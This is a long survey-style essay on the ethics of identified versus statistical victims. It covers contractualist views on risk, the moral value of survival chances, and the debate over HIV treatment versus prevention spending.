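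Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. A government could pay that sum to each victim, or it could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Each resident's expected payment is 50 cents either way, and the expected total is $5 million. If the government raised the advance payment to a dollar, every risk-neutral resident would have better prospects under the advance scheme. Nobody could then reasonably object to that scheme, and the government would owe Jeb nothing after the accident, a result Endörfer calls callous.

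A defender might answer that everyone has a duty to aid people who are badly hurt. Endörfer replies that if this aid stops at an ambulance and emergency surgery, Jeb remains much worse off than he needs to be. If the aid is worth as much to him as the $500,000, then an ex post contractualist can rely on it too, and can permit air travel because nobody is left with a heavy burden. Frick's theory would then lose its advantage of being less restrictive. It would lose less than Endörfer suggests, though, because many of the disputed risks are of death, and no payment makes up for a child's death in Mass Vaccination.

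Two other replies appeal to what residents would want. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai argues that a guaranteed payment after an accident would relieve people's fear. Endörfer thinks a slightly larger advance payment would compensate for the fear of a one-in-a-million event. Residents might also prefer insurance because they are averse to risk, but Endörfer thinks most would give it up for, say, $10,000 in cash. At that price the scheme would cost $100 billion. Contractualists don't add up different people's burdens, so they can object to this cost only if some individual's share is too large.

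### One trapped miner and a hundred workers

The risky vaccine is in every child's interest when the alternative is the leg vaccine. But in most public decisions, people's interests conflict from the start, as in the case of the trapped miner, whom Rüger calls Jones. The money for his rescue could instead pay for safety work that cuts each of 100 other workers' risk of death from 3% to 1%.

Frick compares Jones with one worker at a time. If we had to choose between saving Ann from certain death and reducing Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%, we should clearly save Ann. Each of the hundred workers has the same claim as Bob, worth 0.2 on Rüger's scale, while Jones's claim is worth 10. Since the theory doesn't allow the workers to combine their claims, a hundred claims of 0.2 have no more force than one. Rescuing Jones therefore takes priority, even though reducing the risk for all hundred workers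 would prevent two expected deaths.

Frick accuses ex post contractualists of covertly relying on aggregation here. They give a full-strength claim to whichever worker would die, although no individual worker is anywhere near certain to die, because the group is large enough that someone probably will.

Rüger first answers that this is a different kind of adding up. If the safety money went on aspirin for workers who get headaches from the stuffy air, it would spare no worker anything worse than a headache, however many workers there were. But when many small risks lead to a death, one person suffers the whole of it. Rüger also answers that ex post contractualists need not abandon Jones, because the safety work has only about a 27% chance of saving exactly two workers, about a 60% chance of saving two or more, and a 13% chance of saving nobody.

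Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes an ex post rule that takes such chances into account by comparing the expected strength of the strongest complaint against each option. This rule also favors the rescue in the mine case as it stands. Jones's complaint against being left to die has a strength of 10. If officials rescue him, there is an 87% chance that some worker will have an equally strong complaint, so its expected strength is 8.7. Thinking that we should rescue Jones is therefore not yet a reason to prefer one theory to the other. The theories disagree about the vaccines, where Rüger's rule favors the leg vaccine over the risky one.

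### The size of the risk, and the name

Frick uses the argument about Jones to defend giving priority to identified people. But Bob is also identified, and his claim is still weak. If a rescue would only raise Jones's chance of survival from 97% to 99%, his claim would be no stronger than any other miner's, even if his photograph were on every front page. Publishing photographs of all hundred workers wouldn't strengthen their claims either. Rüger likewise observes that the argument favors an identified person only when that person has the strongest claim, so it gives no reason to favor someone for being identified.

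Both of the official's verdicts follow. Replacing Maria with Patient 4417 changes nobody's prospects, so the verdict must stay the same. When a thousand people share the danger, each has a claim of 0.01 against Peter's claim of 2, so the official should save the leg. If four people shared one expected death, each would have a 25% risk and a claim of 2.5, which outweighs Peter's. Among six people, each claim drops to about 1.7, and the official should save Peter's leg. In both groups, nobody is certain to die and the official may know everyone's name, so the verdict changes because each person's risk is smaller.

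Identification can still matter indirectly because it provides information about risk. Suppose officials hear that one of the 101 miners is trapped and, like Jones, is certain to die without a rescue, but they can't find out which miner it is. As far as they know, a rescue would raise each miner's chance of survival by about 1 percentage point, and the safety work would raise it by almost 2. Each miner's prospects are then better if the officials do the safety work and leave the trapped man to die.

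### Victims whom nobody can pick out

This result depends on whether the theory uses objective or epistemic probabilities. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the objective probability of heads is one half. After the toss, while the coin is still hidden, it has already landed heads or tails, and the probability of one half is only epistemic, meaning that it describes what the observer doesn't know. Frick uses epistemic probabilities and holds that the difference between the two kinds doesn't matter morally.

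Rüger tests this with a change to the genotype vaccine. Officials have tested all the children and found that exactly 1,000 have the fatal genotype, but a computer failure has destroyed the list of names. The vaccine will still kill the same number of children, but each child's expected utility is now 9.99, so Frick's theory permits the vaccine, which it rules out when the list survives. Frick accepts something close to this for cases where a genetic test would be very expensive. Officials can then tell each child that the vaccine will very probably help, given reasonable limits on what they can spend to find out more.

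Rüger thinks the list can't matter so much. Suppose there are two such vaccines, each certain to fail a different thousand children, and nobody knows which children they are. The officials have no reason to prefer either, so they pick one at random. Then they recover the list for the vaccine they picked. Rüger says they shouldn't switch to the other, because this would be a second lottery, held only for the benefit of children who had lost the first.

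Frick's theory requires the switch, since each child on the list now has a claim of 9.99 against the chosen vaccine and nobody else has a claim above 0.01. Frick has a principled reason for this, drawn from the problem of medical experiments that troubled Scanlon. Frick requires each separate act to be justifiable to every person at the time of that act, and experimenting on people drafted at random fails this test. If losing a fair draw doesn't oblige someone to undergo an experiment, it is hard to see why it should oblige a child to accept a useless vaccine. The drawback is that officials may have to change vaccines every time they recover another list.

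Rüger's other example, Glass Box Villain, is harder to answer. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose where to shoot. If you choose the last box, which is made of ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If you choose the other 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing each person's utility from 10 to 9.5. You can see that Zeta is in the last box. Every contractualist would protect Zeta, who could lose 10, while nobody else could lose more than 0.5.

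Now make the boxes opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. For each hostage, the expected utilities are

25 boxes: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) = 9.52

last box: (1/26 × 0) + (25/26 × 10) = 9.62

Choosing the last box is in every hostage's interest ex ante, so under Frick's theory you should let the villain kill the person inside. With only fifteen heavy boxes, the figures would be 9.53 and 9.38, and you would have to protect that person. Rüger thinks this is the kind of aggregation contractualists set out to avoid, because whether someone dies depends on how many people face a minor injury, even though adding more people doesn't give any of them more to lose.

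Frick calls this effect "counting the numbers without aggregating". The number of boxes affects each hostage's own odds, so nobody has to add up different people's losses. Rüger admits that someone who accepts the ex ante standard will accept the result. Frick can't reply that somebody is already in the last box and that shooting at it is therefore not in everyone's interest. He ignores the same kind of fact when he permits a vaccine that will fail 1,000 unknown children.

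Żuradzki objects more generally that an official's duty would depend on what the official knows, and even on how willing they are to find out. A cheaper genetic test could change which vaccine is right even if nothing about the children changed. Frick's view can rule out deliberate ignorance, since officials can't use ignorance as an excuse if the test is "simple and costless". Żuradzki points out that this leaves open what they should do if the test is neither free nor extremely expensive.

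Dependence on information is not a fault in itself. A doctor's duty also changes when a new test shows which treatment is likely to work better. But the officials already know that 1,000 children will die, and they learn from the list only which ones.

### Counting only objective risk

Steuwer keeps the ex ante comparison but discounts claims only for objective risk. If someone's fate is already fixed, their claim has full strength, even if nobody knows who they are.

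In one example, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California to stop a deadly pathogen. If it chooses Florida, a man named Johnson will lose his leg. If it chooses California, the hazard will kill exactly one of forty million people, who has a rare genetic predisposition. On Frick's theory, each Californian has only a tiny claim, so the government should choose California. Steuwer says that the person with the predisposition is already a particular individual who is certain to die if the government chooses California, so it must choose Florida. In a second example, an indeterministic roulette wheel will select the Californian who dies. Before it spins, nobody is certain to die, so Steuwer agrees with Frick that the government should spare Johnson.

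Steuwer's argument concerns what it means to justify an act to someone. The president could apologize to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, who will die, or to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". Both apologies are to one particular person, and adding a name and birth date gives no extra reason to care about her. Contractualists already consider complaints that nobody has made, so Steuwer sees no reason to let missing information weaken a complaint. An apology to whoever the wheel will select is different, because there is no such person before it spins. If the government took Johnson's leg to avoid using the wheel, nobody could ever tell him whose life he had saved.

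A medical example supports the same conclusion. A doctor must give two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, the same treatment. They have different diseases, and any treatment that is better for one disease is worse for the other. The doctor doesn't know who has which disease, so could treat their prospects as identical and their interests as the same. Steuwer thinks the doctor should instead compare the interests of the patient with one disease with those of the patient with the other, because their interests conflict whether or not the doctor can match the patients to the diseases.

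Steuwer's version removes the problems that Rüger raised about missing names.

| Choice | Is the victim's fate already fixed? | Do the officials know who it is? | Frick's version | Steuwer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or leg vaccine | No, if each failure is due to chance | No | Risky vaccine | Risky vaccine |
| Genotype or leg vaccine, list available | Yes | Yes | Leg vaccine | Leg vaccine |
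| Genotype or leg vaccine, list lost | Yes | No | Either vaccine's victims are unknown, so use the genotype vaccine | Leg vaccine |
| Last box or 25 boxes, all opaque | Yes | No | Shoot at the last box | Shoot at the 25 boxes |

The two versions also disagree about the selection swap. Before the hospital draws the recipient of the drug, each of the ten patients has a claim of 1 against Peter's 2. After the draw, one patient has a claim of 10. Steuwer's version therefore favors Peter before the draw and the drug afterwards, as long as the draw is genuinely random. A draw based on the patients' birthdays wouldn't count, because the result would already be fixed. Frick's version favors Peter both times, because the official knows no more after the draw than before, unless the official could easily ask the hospital who won.

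One may doubt that so much should depend on the mechanism, since a vaccine that kills one person in a million through a random mutation would then be easier to justify than one that kills as many through an inherited allergy. Steuwer accepts this and cites a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. In the story, bomber crews on a Pacific island had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights with heavier bomb loads, and sparing the rest, would have doubled that chance, but the base rejected the proposal. Steuwer thinks the objection was to dooming particular pilots, and that it would have been just as strong if nobody had known which planes lacked the fuel to return.

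Steuwer's distinction also seems to disappear if there are no objective chances, because physics then fixes in advance who every victim will be. Rüger considers it a weakness for a moral theory to depend on whether such chances exist. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level of description. Even if the position of every particle fixes how a coin will land, the history of the world described in terms of people and coins does not. People also make choices at that level, since they can decide to toss a coin but not to toss it with a force of exactly 0.18346 newtons. By this standard, car crashes and construction accidents are matters of chance, while a fatal allergy is not.

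### How many statistical deaths are too many

Steuwer's version still leaves people without a fixed fate at a disadvantage, however many of them will die. The same problem led Frick to limit the theory. If the safety measures would benefit 1,000 workers, they would prevent twenty deaths on average. Each worker's claim is still only 0.2, so the theory favors Jones. Frick admits that the theory "goes too far" here, and that beyond some number of expected deaths, which may be more or less than twenty, we should let Jones die. The problem can be solved only "by scaling back the ambitions of contractualism as a moral theory". Other moral principles, such as concern for an act's effect on overall well-being, must then help decide.

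Rüger replies that ex post contractualists can use the same principles. They could approve the risky vaccine because a million paralyzed legs are a greater total loss than a thousand deaths (2 million against 10,000 on Rüger's scale). The appeal to well-being also doesn't help the person in the last box, because 25 losses of 0.5 add up to 12.5, more than the loss of 10 from one death. Rüger also wonders what role contractualism still has if other principles override it whenever it gives an unwelcome answer.

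Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, considers a more lenient version of the ex ante view that allows partial aggregation. Many claims can together outweigh a stronger one if each is strong enough to be relevant to it, so enough broken legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. This doesn't help when each person's risk is very small. Suppose an indeterministic lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, and you can save either those 800 or a Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker has a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is too small to be relevant to Ted's certain death, so on this view you must save Ted. You must even save Ted's left hand when a lottery will kill a trillion of Andromeda's quintillion inhabitants. Francis regards this as a refutation of the ex ante view.

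Francis also doubts that Frick's additional principles can help. A principle about well-being must allow 800 deaths to outweigh one without allowing any number of headaches to outweigh a death. Anyone who found such a principle would already know how to aggregate under risk and would not need Frick's theory in these cases.

Steuwer defends the priority for Ted's side of such choices by arguing that the official is choosing between one person and a slight reduction in risk for each of a great many, not between one person and hundreds who will die. If ten of forty million Californians will die at random, each has a one in four million risk of death. None of them could refuse to call an ambulance for Johnson merely because it had a one in four million chance of running them over. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, since millions of people run a small risk and hundreds of them will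 die.

Steuwer also points to a vaccine that spares all forty million Californians a two-month limp and kills about ten of them. Most people would permit it. Most people would also save Johnson's leg before sparing any number of others a temporary limp. If they then put preventing the ten deaths ahead of saving Johnson's leg, their preferences are circular. Steuwer avoids this by putting the leg first. Francis answers that partial aggregation produces such circles even when there is no risk, so they are no special reason to accept the ex ante verdict. Steuwer allows exceptions when the number of deaths is high enough, just as many people think preventing a catastrophe may override someone's rights.

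Francis also rejects the usual ex post views, because they give someone in a large group a strong claim that no individual member has. The alternative is to decide separately whether a claim is relevant and how much it weighs. A person with a 1-in-10,000 risk of death has a claim that is relevant even against someone facing certain death, because both could lose equally much, but it has a ten-thousandth of the weight. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die, while a hundred Texans are certain to die, and you know everyone's name, Francis would protect the New Yorkers, since this saves 800 lives on average. In the official's case, the thousand people's claims would presumably be relevant to the loss of a leg. Together they weigh 10 against Peter's 2, so an official who treats Maria should protect the thousand too.

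## Concentrated risk and the value of a chance to survive

Several philosophers have looked for a more modest argument than Frick's for favoring the trapped miner. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), Norman Daniels discusses Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. He compares her with the children who will fall into wells next year unless someone caps the wells better. Daniels at first saw no moral force in the preference for Jessica, but arguments for and against it, from consequentialists and their opponents, convinced him that reasonable people can disagree.

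The argument in its favor is that "the concentration of risk matters morally". Żuradzki explains it with the five women, of whom Alice and one of the other four will die if you do nothing. Alice is worse off than any of her friends when you decide, because she has no chance of surviving without your help, while each of the others has a 75% chance if you save Alice instead of protecting them. If a hundred friends shared the danger, each would have a 99% chance, and the reason to save Alice would be stronger. It makes no difference whether any of the women know they are in danger.

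Daniels doesn't say how much a concentrated risk counts for. In a 2015 chapter he wrote that it "may matter morally in breaking ties but not do more". If it only breaks ties, the official may rescue the trapped man instead of doing safety work that would lower the risk of death for 100 miners by exactly one percentage point each. The man would lose that priority if the work lowered each miner's risk by 1.0001 points. Daniels also leaves open the political question of how a policy should take account of reasonable disagreement.

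Żuradzki objects that the same concern for chances can work against an identified person. Suppose Anthony and four other men will all die if you do nothing. You can save Anthony, or you can save one of the other four without knowing which. Saving Anthony leaves the other four with no chance, while the second option gives each of them a 25% chance and leaves only Anthony with none. If chances are a good to be shared fairly, the second option is fairer, even though it abandons the only identified man. Daniels could accept this, because all five men start with the same risk, but then his argument gives priority to people in greater danger, not to identified people as such.

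### Good for whom?

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts instead from the idea that doing wrong often means wronging someone, as when I ignore your SOS, and asks what each option does for particular people. Żuradzki reports two principles from the paper, both applying when other things are equal.

- **Concentrate good effects.** If either choice will be very bad for one person, do something very good for one person rather than something quite good for each of four.
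- **Distribute bad effects.** If either choice will be very good for one person, do something quite bad for each of four people rather than something very bad for one.

Saving Alice is very good for Alice and very bad for the friend who dies. Protecting the friends is very bad for Alice, and how good it is for any one friend depends on whether there is a fact about which of them would have died. If Dorothea would have died, protecting them is very good for Dorothea, and neither choice is better than the other. If there is no such fact, you can say only that you raised each woman's chance of survival from 75% to 100%, which is quite good for each of the four. Under the first principle, you should then save Alice.

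The second principle reverses the result for Anthony. Saving him takes a 25% chance of survival away from each of four men, which is quite bad for each, while saving one of the four is very bad for Anthony. The argument again requires that there be no fact about which of the four would have survived. If there were, saving Anthony would be very bad for that particular man.

Żuradzki thinks this condition is precise but looks morally arbitrary. In the choice between vaccines, the leg vaccine saves about a thousand children whom the risky one would have failed to protect. If those failures would have been due to chance, the thousand are no particular children, and Hare's principles give officials an extra reason to use the risky vaccine. If the failures would have depended on a gene, the leg vaccine does something very good for a thousand actual children, and the extra reason disappears. Steuwer's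 theory has a similar problem. Hare's principles matter less in practice, though, because Hare says the obligation to help two statistical people is stronger than the obligation to help one identified person. They could not justify rescuing the trapped miner if that meant two expected deaths.

*Statistical Victims and the Value of Security*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, sides with Francis against Steuwer on whether such help is only a tiny benefit to each of many people. A gang exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of being killed. Street patrols that halve the risk may bring only tiny benefits, but if the police capture the gang, they prevent killings that would certainly have happened, and escaping murder is a large benefit. Hare could agree that fewer people die and still ask who received the benefit. If nobody can truthfully be named, even in principle,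 the disagreement is over whether a benefit must belong to a particular person to count as large.

### Is a chance worth having if you die anyway?

Hare also has a more basic objection to treating chances as goods. People want to live, and once they have survived or died, how good their chance was makes hardly any difference to how well off they are. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, agrees that fairness doesn't apply directly to risks and prospects, and names Daniels and Frick among those who think it does. He thinks only what happens to people counts. He extends this to economic inequality, so his view seems to imply that having a racial minority overrepresented among the poor doesn't in itself make the gap between rich and poor more unfair.

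Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, defend the opposite view. In one of their examples, Bob's father has a spare watch and plans to give it to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged. He would be satisfied if his father tossed a coin for it instead, even if he lost, because he values the chance of getting the watch despite not wanting the watch itself.

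Stefánsson and Bradley argue that having a chance is part of what it is for Bob to be treated fairly, so his father couldn't treat him fairly without giving him one. This is their reply to the natural objection that Bob wants fair treatment and values the coin only as a means to it. One could also describe the outcome more fully, as "no watch, but fair treatment", and insist that Bob cares only about outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley think this concedes their point, because the fair outcome differs from the unfair one only in that Bob had a chance.

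Stefánsson and Bradley also have a formal argument against Chance Neutrality, the thesis that once you know whether something happened, its earlier chance should no longer matter to you. The Principal Principle requires anyone who knows the objective chance of an event to be exactly that confident that it will happen. Stefánsson and Bradley prove that the two together entail Linearity, which means that a lottery is worth the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. If rationality requires the Principal Principle but not Linearity, as they hold, then it can't require Chance Neutrality.

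The proof shows that people like Bob are not irrational. It doesn't establish that an official owes strangers a share of the chances, and Eyal could accept every step of it. The main support for that further claim is the thought that if two patients need the same kidney and nothing distinguishes them, tossing a coin is better than handing it to one of them.

### Survival chances with decreasing value

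In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, H. Orri Stefánsson builds a theory on the kidney case and applies it to the mine. Stefánsson proposes that a gain in a person's chance of survival matters more the lower that chance already is, much as a first pair of shoes is worth more to you than a tenth. The proposal resembles the priority view, which Stefánsson takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and which holds that a gain in welfare matters more, morally, the worse off the recipient is. The moral value of a survival chance p is v(p), where v is a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly. The value of a policy is the sum of the gains in v over everyone it affects.

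He illustrates this with the square root, v(p) = √p. A coin toss for the kidney is then worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, while giving it to either patient outright is worth √1 + √0 = 1.

Stefánsson's own calculation for the mine starts from 100 miners who each have a survival chance of 0.8. Raising each chance by one percentage point is worth about 0.56, against 1 for saving a man who would otherwise certainly die. Frick's numbers give a closer contest. Safety work that cuts each miner's risk from 3% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 0.97 to 0.99, and

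100 × (√0.99 − √0.97) ≈ 100 × (0.99499 − 0.98489) ≈ 1.01

The rescue is worth √1 − √0 = 1. The safety work, which saves two expected lives among the hundred, is therefore worth slightly more than saving the one person in the mine.

That ratio follows from the function. Raising someone's chance from p to p + d adds d / (√(p + d) + √p) to the total. When both chances are close to 1, the denominator is close to 2, so each expected life saved among people who are already fairly safe counts for about half as much as the certain rescue of someone who would otherwise die. The denominator never exceeds 2, so with this function no identified person can outweigh more than two expected lives. When both chances are low, the denominator is below 1, and an expected life counts for more than a certain rescue.

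| Choice | Expected lives saved, identified v. statistical | Value of saving the identified person | Value of helping the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, or four friends raised from 0.75 to 1 | 1 v. 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Anthony, or four men raised from 0 to 0.25 | 1 v. 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Trapped miner, or 100 miners raised from 0.97 to 0.99 | 1 v. 2 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Trapped miner, or 100 miners raised from 0.50 to 0.52 | 1 v. 2 | 1 | 1.40 |
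| Maria, or 1,000 people raised from 0.999 to 1 | 1 v. 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The square root is only an illustration, and the theory does not require it. With a cube root, the value for the safety work in the third row would be 0.68, and the official should rescue the miner.

The last row bears on the official's choice between saving lives and saving Peter's leg. If one can put the leg on the same scale, an official who follows the square root may treat Maria but leave the thousand unprotected only if the leg is worth more than half a life. On Rüger's scale the leg is worth a fifth of a life, so the official should protect the thousand as well. Frick's theory permits different verdicts in the two cases, but Stefánsson's does not with these numbers. Both theories give Maria priority over the thousand in a direct choice.

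### Four conditions on any defense

Stefánsson lists four conditions that a justification of the priority for identified people should meet, and uses them to criticize earlier attempts.

The priority given to the trapped man must have a limit. If the official could instead raise the survival chances of ten million miners by ten percentage points each, he should let the man die. Frick needs a second principle, about well-being, to reach this answer. In Stefánsson's theory, the same curve that favors the trapped man in small cases also sets the limit. If the miners' chances start at 0.8 and the curve is the square root, the safety work is worth more than 542,000 times as much as the rescue.

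It must also be more than a tie-breaker, which rules out Daniels's version. We should sometimes accept somewhat more expected deaths to save someone from near-certain death. With the square root, the 1.0001 points that decided the case for Daniels make no difference, because the safety work is still worth only about 0.56.

The third condition is that the priority should weaken where everyone is in danger. In a country with poor health care, the people who would benefit from a cheap public program also have a low chance of survival. It would be unfair to them to spend as large a share of the budget on a few dying patients as a rich country can justify. The fourth row of the table shows this result.

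Finally, the justification must respect the equal worth of human lives. Stefánsson doubts that the philosopher Michael Slote's appeal to empathy does so, since people empathize more with some than with others, and some people may arouse no empathy in anyone. Under Stefánsson's theory, raising a chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same value whoever receives it. The trapped miner comes first because of his chance of survival, and any of the others would come first if they were in his position.

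Meeting the first two conditions is easier than saying where the limit lies. Stefánsson objects that Frick has no principled way to weigh fairness against numbers, but his own theory faces the same problem in choosing between a square root and a cube root. Unlike Frick's theory, though, it requires anyone who chooses a curve for the mine to use the same curve for the kidney and the public health program.

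### A Pigou-Dalton principle for chances

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, it is better to give a fixed benefit to a worse-off person than to someone better off by at least that amount. Stefánsson applies it to chances of survival in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*. Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next twelve months, and Bogart has about a 67% chance. They are alike in every other relevant way, and you can raise either man's chance by ten percentage points. Under the principle, it is better to help Ahmed. You could explain that choice to Bogart by pointing out that he was already more likely to live, but you would have no comparable explanation for Ahmed if you helped Bogart.

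The principle implies a version of the rule of rescue, the felt duty to save people in immediate danger, if we add a modest assumption about when one large benefit outweighs many small ones. It does so without mentioning mines or identified people. In this paper, rescue would give the trapped miner a 98% chance of survival, while the safety work would raise the chance for each of the other 100 from 98% to 98.98%. Both options would save the same number of lives on average, but Stefánsson thinks rescuing the man is better.

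Stefánsson lists Matthew Adler's *Welfarism, Equity, and the Choice Between Statistical and Identified Victims* (2015) among the works that reject the priority for identified people. As Voorhoeve (2013) explains in a review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, Adler wants large public policies to maximize the expected total of well-being, with extra weight for the well-being of people who are badly off. That extra weight depends on how people's lives actually go, and a miner who dies in a later accident fares as badly as one who dies today. So if the miners are otherwise alike, the two policies in Stefánsson's example come out equal, and Adler's view does not favor the trapped miner.

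Adler's argument for the extra weight is that a worse-off person has a stronger claim to help. Stefánsson borrows the argument and replaces well-being with the chance of survival. Adler acknowledges that such reasoning can support a related principle about people's expected well-being, but he rejects that conclusion because of State Dominance. Under this rule, option A must be at least as good as option B if A's outcome is at least as good as B's however the world turns out.

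The two principles clash in the kidney case. If the coin lands heads, Annabelle lives and Beatrice dies, and if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Both outcomes are as good as giving Annabelle the kidney outright, so by State Dominance the toss can't be an improvement. Stefánsson rejects State Dominance for choices that affect several people, arguing that it stops a public official from properly respecting their preferences. One could instead keep the rule by counting "had a fair chance" as part of the loser's outcome. Eyal would reject that description, so the dispute still depends on whether a chance is worth anything to someone who loses.

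### A streetlamp, an oracle and a lifeboat

Eyal's best-known example comes from the volume that Cohen and colleagues edited. During the Blitz, you work in a power station and notice that a lit streetlamp is making a house an easy target. Turning it off will be expensive. It may well save the residents, but the city has no empty lots, so the bomb will hit another house instead. You would pay to move the danger without reducing it. Stefánsson accepts that you have a reason to pay if the other house will be hit at random, because everyone in the city then has a similar chance of surviving and nobody has a very low one. He suggests that some of our reluctance to turn off the lamp comes from not wanting to play an active part in the other family's death, though he admits that this may not explain all of it.

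A related worry is that someone who values equal chances would pay to stay ignorant. Suppose two vaccines are equally effective, but one will kill a particular child with a known mutation and the other will kill one child at random. Stefánsson prefers the second and would pay extra for it. If an oracle then offers to reveal which child will die, an official who cares about chances relative to the available evidence should refuse, since the answer would reduce that child's chance of survival to zero.

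To avoid this, Stefánsson, like Steuwer, uses objective chances of a kind that can exist even if physics already fixes the result. The oracle's answer changes what the official knows but not those chances. New evidence that Daphne is likely to live is welcome, but it doesn't make her life go better. So on this view, whether an official has identified the person in danger has no weight of its own, and a name or a photograph could change a verdict only by mistake. Awkwardly, this means the official should still pay extra for the second vaccine even if the oracle has already named the child that vaccine will kill. Stefánsson accepts this but suspects that we can't really imagine knowing the result of a random process in advance.

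Timing is a problem even when chances are objective. After the coin toss, the losing patient has no chance, which seems to justify a second toss. Stefánsson answers that the first toss already satisfied both claims as well as possible, whereas a mine collapse creates a new and stronger claim. This matters for the selection swap, in which a hospital has drawn, or will draw, one of ten patients to receive a drug. Before the draw, paying for the drug raises ten people's chances from 0 to 0.1, which is worth about 3.2 under the square-root formula. Afterwards, it raises one person's chance from 0 to 1, which is worth 1. Taken literally, the formula favors ten patients awaiting the draw over one already selected. Stefánsson's answer about the coin suggests that a fair draw shouldn't change the drug's value, but that doesn't follow from the formula alone.

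In a larger version of Anthony's case, you can either save one person from certain death or raise a million people's chance of survival from zero to one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is the same, but taking the square root of each person's chance makes the second option worth 1,000 and the first worth 1. There is about a 37% chance that the second option will save nobody. Stefánsson replies that choosing it doesn't fail to favor identified people, because *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* defines them as people at high risk, and everyone here is at high risk. To those who find the verdict absurd, he says that any theory that adds up small benefits has such results, and that Parfit warned against the mistake of ignoring tiny effects on very many people.

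Stefánsson's reply to the last objection does more damage to the theory. Suppose four people are in one lifeboat and one is in another, and you can reach only one boat. Under the square root, the best option is a lottery that gives the four a 94% chance and the one a 6% chance, because this is worth 4.12 and saving the four for certain is worth 4. With 99 people against one, the best option still carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000 of saving only the one. Many people would think it wrong to run any such risk. Stefánsson therefore suggests that, although an extra chance of survival is worth less over most of the range as a person's chance grows, its value may rise again close to certainty, as many people feel it does for their own lives. He concedes that officials would then have to raise one person's chance from 0.99 to 1 before raising another's from 0.59 to 0.60.

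That repair affects cases in which a tester replaces one certain death with many tiny risks. For each of the thousand people who share Maria's danger, removing the risk raises the chance of survival from 0.999 to 1, where the curve would turn upward. Removing all their risks might then be worth more than 0.5, and even more than saving Maria if the curve rises steeply enough. In the mine example, Stefánsson assumes that the other miners are not yet in that range, and he says he can't state with any precision how much the value should rise.

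## Treating people who are ill or preventing new cases

Health ministries have faced a large-scale version of the choice between Maria and the thousand since HIV drugs became affordable. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell that the immune system needs, and doctors follow the disease by counting them. Antiretroviral drugs control the virus but don't cure it, so patients must take them for life. People whose count drops below 350 per cubic millimeter will probably die within five years without treatment, according to Collier and Manning (2015), but can live nearly normal lives with it. A ministry can spend its money on drugs for these people or on condoms, counseling and other ways of preventing new infections.

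In 2002 Elliot Marseille and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that HIV prevention in sub-Saharan Africa should come before treatment, even if this left patients with supportive care and no drugs. Their main evidence was a cost comparison, reported by KFF Health News under the headline *HIV Prevention 28 Times More Cost-Effective Than Treatment in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2002). Peter Piot, then head of the United Nations AIDS program, and two colleagues replied in a letter, *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic*. They accepted that the ratio might be 28 to 1 but noted that it had been more than 200 to 1 two years earlier, and they expected it to keep falling.

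Economists continued to rank treatment low. *How economists got Africa's AIDS epidemic wrong* describes a World Bank review of 60 health measures that placed antiretroviral treatment 45th, at a cost of $350 to $500 for each year of healthy life in the easiest settings. But drug prices and aid budgets did not stay at the levels the calculations had assumed. Over (2011), in *Achieving an AIDS Transition*, reports that the number of patients on the drugs in poorer countries rose from under 100,000 in 2003 to more than 6 million at the end of 2010. Money was still short, and for every person who started treatment in 2009, about two others became infected.

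### The case for saving the most lives

Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, whose remark about statistical lives Żuradzki quotes, made the ethical case for prevention in 2009. They argue that because lives have equal worth, saving more of them is better, provided that officials choose the beneficiaries fairly. In an earlier chapter, *Ethical Issues in Resource Allocation, Research, and New Product Development*, they call an allocation unsatisfactory if it ignores equity. They deny that equity favors people who are already ill.

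*Treatment, Prevention, and Bad Bioethics* (2012), a philosopher's blog post, sets out Brock and Wikler's replies to three arguments for treatment. The first appeals to the rule of rescue. Brock and Wikler accept that people feel a duty to rescue but want a reason for turning that feeling into a principle.

The second argument is based on urgency. If a clinic runs short of a drug for a month, it should treat the most urgent cases first, because the others can wait until the next delivery and everyone may survive. Brock and Wikler think this is the only reason for putting urgent cases first. It doesn't apply when the shortage is permanent, because the people who wait also die, though later.

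The third argument for favoring treatment is that sick people are worse off than healthy ones. Brock and Wikler answer that without prevention, some of the healthy will become just as sick: "The difference is only when each is most badly off." Suppose a patient of 45 needs drugs now, and a girl of 15 will catch the virus at 20 and die at 30. The girl is better off than the patient today, but her life as a whole will go worse.

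Even if timing is irrelevant, officials need to know how many deaths each policy prevents, which is harder to establish than a cost ratio suggests. *Scaling Up AIDS Treatment* (Lamptey and Wilson, 2005) discusses a model of the African epidemic, run up to 2020 by Joshua Salomon and colleagues, that projected about 52 million new infections without new efforts. A treatment-centered policy prevented at most 6% of these infections and reduced AIDS deaths by 13%. A prevention-centered policy prevented 36% of the infections but only about as many deaths by 2020, most of them late in the period. Someone who counted lives saved by 2020 would have had little reason to prefer either policy. Prevention saves more lives only if one also counts people who would have died after 2020, and those people might have received drugs in the meantime.

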